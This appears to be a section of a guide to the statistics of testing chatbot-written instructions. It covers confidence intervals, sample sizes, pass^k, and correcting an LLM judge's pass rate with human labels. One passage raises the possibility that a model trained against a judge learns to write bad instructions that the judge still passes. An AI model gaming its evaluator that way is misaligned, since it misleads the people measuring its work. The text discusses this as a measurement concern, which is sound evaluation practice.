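The most widely taught formula, the Wald interval, is p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n). For 8 out of 10 it gives 55% to 105%, although a rate can't exceed 100%, and for 10 out of 10 it gives 100% with no uncertainty. *Estimating Completion Rates from Small Samples Using Binomial Confidence Intervals* (Sauro and Lewis, 2005) compares it with better methods for usability tests. *Approximate is better than “exact” for interval estimation of binomial proportions* found that Wilson's method stays accurate even with very few people. It also describes a shortcut that behaves similarly, which is to add two successes and two failures before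 using the Wald formula. For 8 out of 10, the shortcut gives 48% to 95%.

With 10 successes out of 10, the Wilson interval is 72% to 100%. *When 100% Really Isn't 100%* advises testers to always report an interval. For tests whose completion rates vary widely, it recommends the Laplace estimate, which adds one success and one failure. This turns 10 out of 10 into 11 out of 12, or 92%.

The router plan's pass mark was 17 of 20 people. If exactly 17 succeed, the interval for the success rate is 64% to 95%, so a pass shows that the text probably works for most people like those in the test, but doesn't show that it works for 85% of them. The interval also doesn't account for recruiting the wrong people. If all 20 were good with routers, the true rate for everyone else could be far below 64%.

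### Comparing two texts

To compare two texts, a tester has to decide how small a difference matters. The approximate number of people needed for each text is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If one text works for 60% of people and the other for 80%, the test needs about 80 people per text. It needs about 350 per text to distinguish 60% from 70%, but only about 12 to distinguish 20% from 70%.

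By this standard, the router plan is too small. With 20 people in each group, it has only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 80%. It could show that the chatbot's steps are far worse than the manual's, but a tie would be very weak evidence that the two work equally well.

The formula also needs a guess at the completion rates, and a bad guess can leave a test too small to detect a difference. Before the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have been enough. Completion was so low in both groups that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A pilot with 10 or 20 people, though too small to measure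 a completion rate precisely, can show that the rate is far below 40%.

### Ten people on the same text

These formulas assume that every attempt is a separate piece of evidence. But if ten people follow the same bad answer, their failures mostly repeat one fact about that answer. When the question is how well a chatbot writes instructions in general, the number of sessions shrinks to an *effective sample size*:

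N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of sessions, m is the number of people on each text, and ρ is the correlation between results on the same text. If ρ is 0 the text makes no difference, and if it is 1 everyone with the same text gets the same result. Suppose ρ is 0.2. The same 100 sessions are then worth very different amounts:

| Design | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 100 texts, one person each | 100 |
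| 20 texts, five people each | 56 |
| 10 texts, ten people each | 36 |
| One text, 100 people | 5 |

The router plan has five people follow each of four chatbot answers. Its 20 sessions provide about as much evidence about the chatbot as 11 sessions that each test a different answer, though all 20 count fully as evidence about those four answers. A company that prints one leaflet should test that leaflet with all its participants, and a company with a chatbot should spread its participants over as many answers as it can.

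The same arithmetic applies when one person does several tasks, because someone who is good with devices will tend to succeed at all of them. When the laboratory researchers pooled results from five tasks, they allowed for this by including each participant's overall skill in the model. The problem also arises with software agents, because running an agent 50 times on one tutorial provides a lot of information about that tutorial but little about the other five.

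### When few people finish

When each step works 95% of the time, about 60% of people finish ten steps and 36% finish twenty. For 90% to finish twenty steps, each step has to work about 99.5% of the time. Low completion rates also mean that comparing two texts takes many people. If a better text raises completion from 5% to 10%, a tester needs about 430 people per text to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

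Testers can get more from the same sessions by recording how far each person got. Suppose 20 people try each of two versions of the router instructions:

| Stage | Reached it with text A | Reached it with text B |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the router | 18 | 12 |
| Joined with the password on the label | 15 | 8 |
| Found the Wireless page | 9 | 5 |
| Online with a new password | 2 | 2 |

Measuring only completion would show a tie. Measuring each stage shows that text A is much better at the beginning and that both texts lose most of the remaining people at the end. The writer should therefore keep A's opening and repair the last steps.

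The laboratory trial did this in three ways. The researchers set an easier milestone for each task, such as moving living cells to fresh containers successfully once instead of three times. These milestones came late in each task and missed most of the early progress, so the researchers also plotted the share of people who completed each step. They then used *ordinal regression*, which combines the stages into one odds ratio for getting further in a task.

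That single number may not show how the difference between the texts varies by stage. In the router example, the odds of reaching the first stage are 18 to 2 with text A and 12 to 8 with text B, a ratio of 6. At the later stages the ratio falls to 4.5, 2.5 and 1. A standard ordinal regression assumes that the ratio is roughly the same at every stage, so testers should check the ratio at each stage before relying on the single number.

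Partial progress can leave the follower worse off than before. A woman who resets her router and then gets stuck, for example, has lost the connection her laptop and television had. A tester should therefore report harm separately and not give half marks to a run that leaves the follower worse off.

### Succeeding every time

A person resetting a router needs to succeed only once, while someone changing a wound dressing every day needs to succeed many times in a row. If each dressing change has a 95% chance of success and the days are independent, the chance of a week without a failure is only 70% (0.95⁷). The measure for repeated success is *pass^k*, the chance that all k attempts succeed. It is stricter than pass@k, the chance that at least one of them does.

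If a task has n recorded runs and c of them succeeded, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With three successes in four runs, pass^1 is 75%, pass^2 is 3/6 or 50%, and pass^4 is zero. The tester then averages each pass^k value over tasks.

Suppose one chatbot gives working instructions 80% of the time on every task, so its pass^4, the chance that four runs all succeed, is 41%. Another always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so its pass^4 is 80%. Both have an 80% completion rate, but the second chatbot is much easier to fix or work around, because its maker can find the tasks it fails and send users who need help with them to a manual. Asking the first chatbot again will usually help, provided the user can tell that the first answer was wrong.

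Barres and colleagues ran each τ²-bench task four times with the models' temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. Scores fell as more runs of the same task had to succeed, and they fell faster on the phone tasks than on the airline tasks. So testers can't assume that one run is enough at temperature zero.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

An LLM judge can rate thousands of texts, which makes chance a minor problem, but its mistakes don't average out. Its passes include most of the sound texts and some of the bad ones:

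p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Here p is the share of texts the judge passes, θ is the true share of sound texts, q₁ is the share of sound texts it passes and q₀ is the share of failing texts it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve this for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it for medical screening. Chang and colleagues trained a small judge that passed 81.4% of the texts human readers considered sound and failed 79.6% of the texts those readers failed. If it passes 60% of a new set, the estimated share of sound texts is (0.60 + 0.796 − 1) / (0.814 + 0.796 − 1), or about 65%.

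With those error rates, the judge would pass 81.4% of the texts if all of them were sound. Correcting a 90% pass rate for these errors would give an impossible estimate, that 114% of the texts are sound. A pass rate slightly above 81.4% could be chance, since that figure comes from only 102 sound texts and has an interval of about 73% to 88%. But a rate of 90% would mean that the judge behaves differently on the new texts, and rounding the estimate down to 100% would hide this. Someone would have to measure the judge's error rates again on the new texts.

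Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the new set has a different share of sound texts, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that these rates often change. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using the same judge error rates for both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

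Training a model against the judge makes this more of a worry. The judge's pass rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 38.5% to 48.6% in the run that controlled length. At the published error rates, the share of sound instructions would have risen from about 30% to 46%, a bigger gain than in the raw scores. But the model may also have learned to write bad instructions that the judge passes. If the judge's accuracy on failing texts dropped from 79.6% to about 65%, the true share would still be about 30%, with no real gain. Chang and colleagues also found an improvement with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges, which makes a wholly false gain unlikely, though all three judges could share some weaknesses.

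### What 200 human labels are worth

Correcting for the judge's errors adds uncertainty. Suppose the judge passes 60% of 7,000 texts. If we estimate its error rates from Chang and colleagues' 200 labelled texts, Lee and colleagues' interval for the share of sound texts runs from 56% to 75%. Judging another million texts would barely narrow that range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

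If people read 200 random texts from the new set and found 65% of them sound, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way, compared with nearly 10 for the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally accurate on sound and failing texts has to be right at least 85% of the time before its corrected estimate can beat the same number of human labels. Chang and colleagues' judge is right about 80% of the time.

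A better method starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) examines methods of this kind. Fiedler gives one, called PPI++:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on all texts − judge's rate on the labelled texts)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the labels. Suppose people find 65% of 200 random texts sound, while the judge passes 62% of those 200 and 60% of the full set. The sample was slightly easier than the rest, so with λ at 0.58 the estimate drops to 63.8%. With a judge this accurate, the adjusted estimate from 200 labels is about as precise as an estimate from 310 labels alone. If the judge is useless, λ is near zero and the judge's verdicts barely change the estimate.

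All these figures estimate the share of texts that readers would accept, not the share that would work, because the error rates measure agreement with readers. The formulas can estimate a completion rate only if the labels come from people who tried to follow the texts.

### A combined budget

Testing methods differ so much in price that a tester should rarely use only one. Chang and colleagues paid about $15 to have GPT-5 judge 7,000 texts and $3,600, or $18 per text, for human labels on 200. A session in which someone follows the instructions costs even more.

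Suppose a company has 1,000 answers its chatbot gave to real questions, 400 of them about software. The prices below are invented, except the judge's.

| Test | Texts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge reads everything | 1,000 | $2 |
| Agents try the software answers, three times with the text and three times with only the goal, at $0.50 a run | 400 | $1,200 |
| Experts check answers that could cause harm, at $50 each | 40 | $2,000 |
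| People follow a random sample, one person per text, at $300 a session | 100 | $30,000 |
| People follow the riskiest answers that the experts cleared, using harmless stand-ins | 20 | $6,000 |

Paying people takes up more than 90% of the money. If a company saves some of it by having them try only the texts that the judge failed, which seem most likely to have faults, the completion rate won't reflect what its customers get. Suppose the judge passes 60 of the 100 random texts, and people succeed with 45 of those and with 14 of the other 40. The completion rate is 59%, with an interval of 49% to 68%. It would have been about 35% if people had tried only the texts that the judge failed, and about 75% if they had tried only those that passed.

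The random sample also tests the judge against real outcomes. In this example, the judge passed 76% of the texts that worked (45 of 59) and rejected 63% of those that didn't (26 of 41). It is therefore worse at predicting success than at predicting readers' opinions, and the company could not have learned this from the published error rates. The judge's verdicts on the remaining 900 texts still add a little precision, about as much as 15 to 20 more sessions would.

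The company can choose more texts from one group if it weights the results afterwards. The judge passed 60% of all the texts, so if the company tries 50 that passed and 50 that failed, and finds completion rates of 75% and 35%, the overall rate is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 35% = 59%. This only works if it picks the texts at random within each group.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare dangers. If nobody comes to harm in 100 sessions, up to about 3% of answers could still be harmful (by a rule of thumb, three divided by the number of sessions). The budget therefore pays for experts and for 20 extra sessions on risky tasks such as erasing a device's settings. The company should report those sessions separately, since adding them to the random sample would make the chatbot look better or worse than it is.

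Since a single failure may be bad luck, the company could reserve some money to have four more people follow each set of instructions that failed in the most puzzling ways. It should draw a new random sample when it changes the chatbot's model, because the completion rate and the judge's error rates may have changed.
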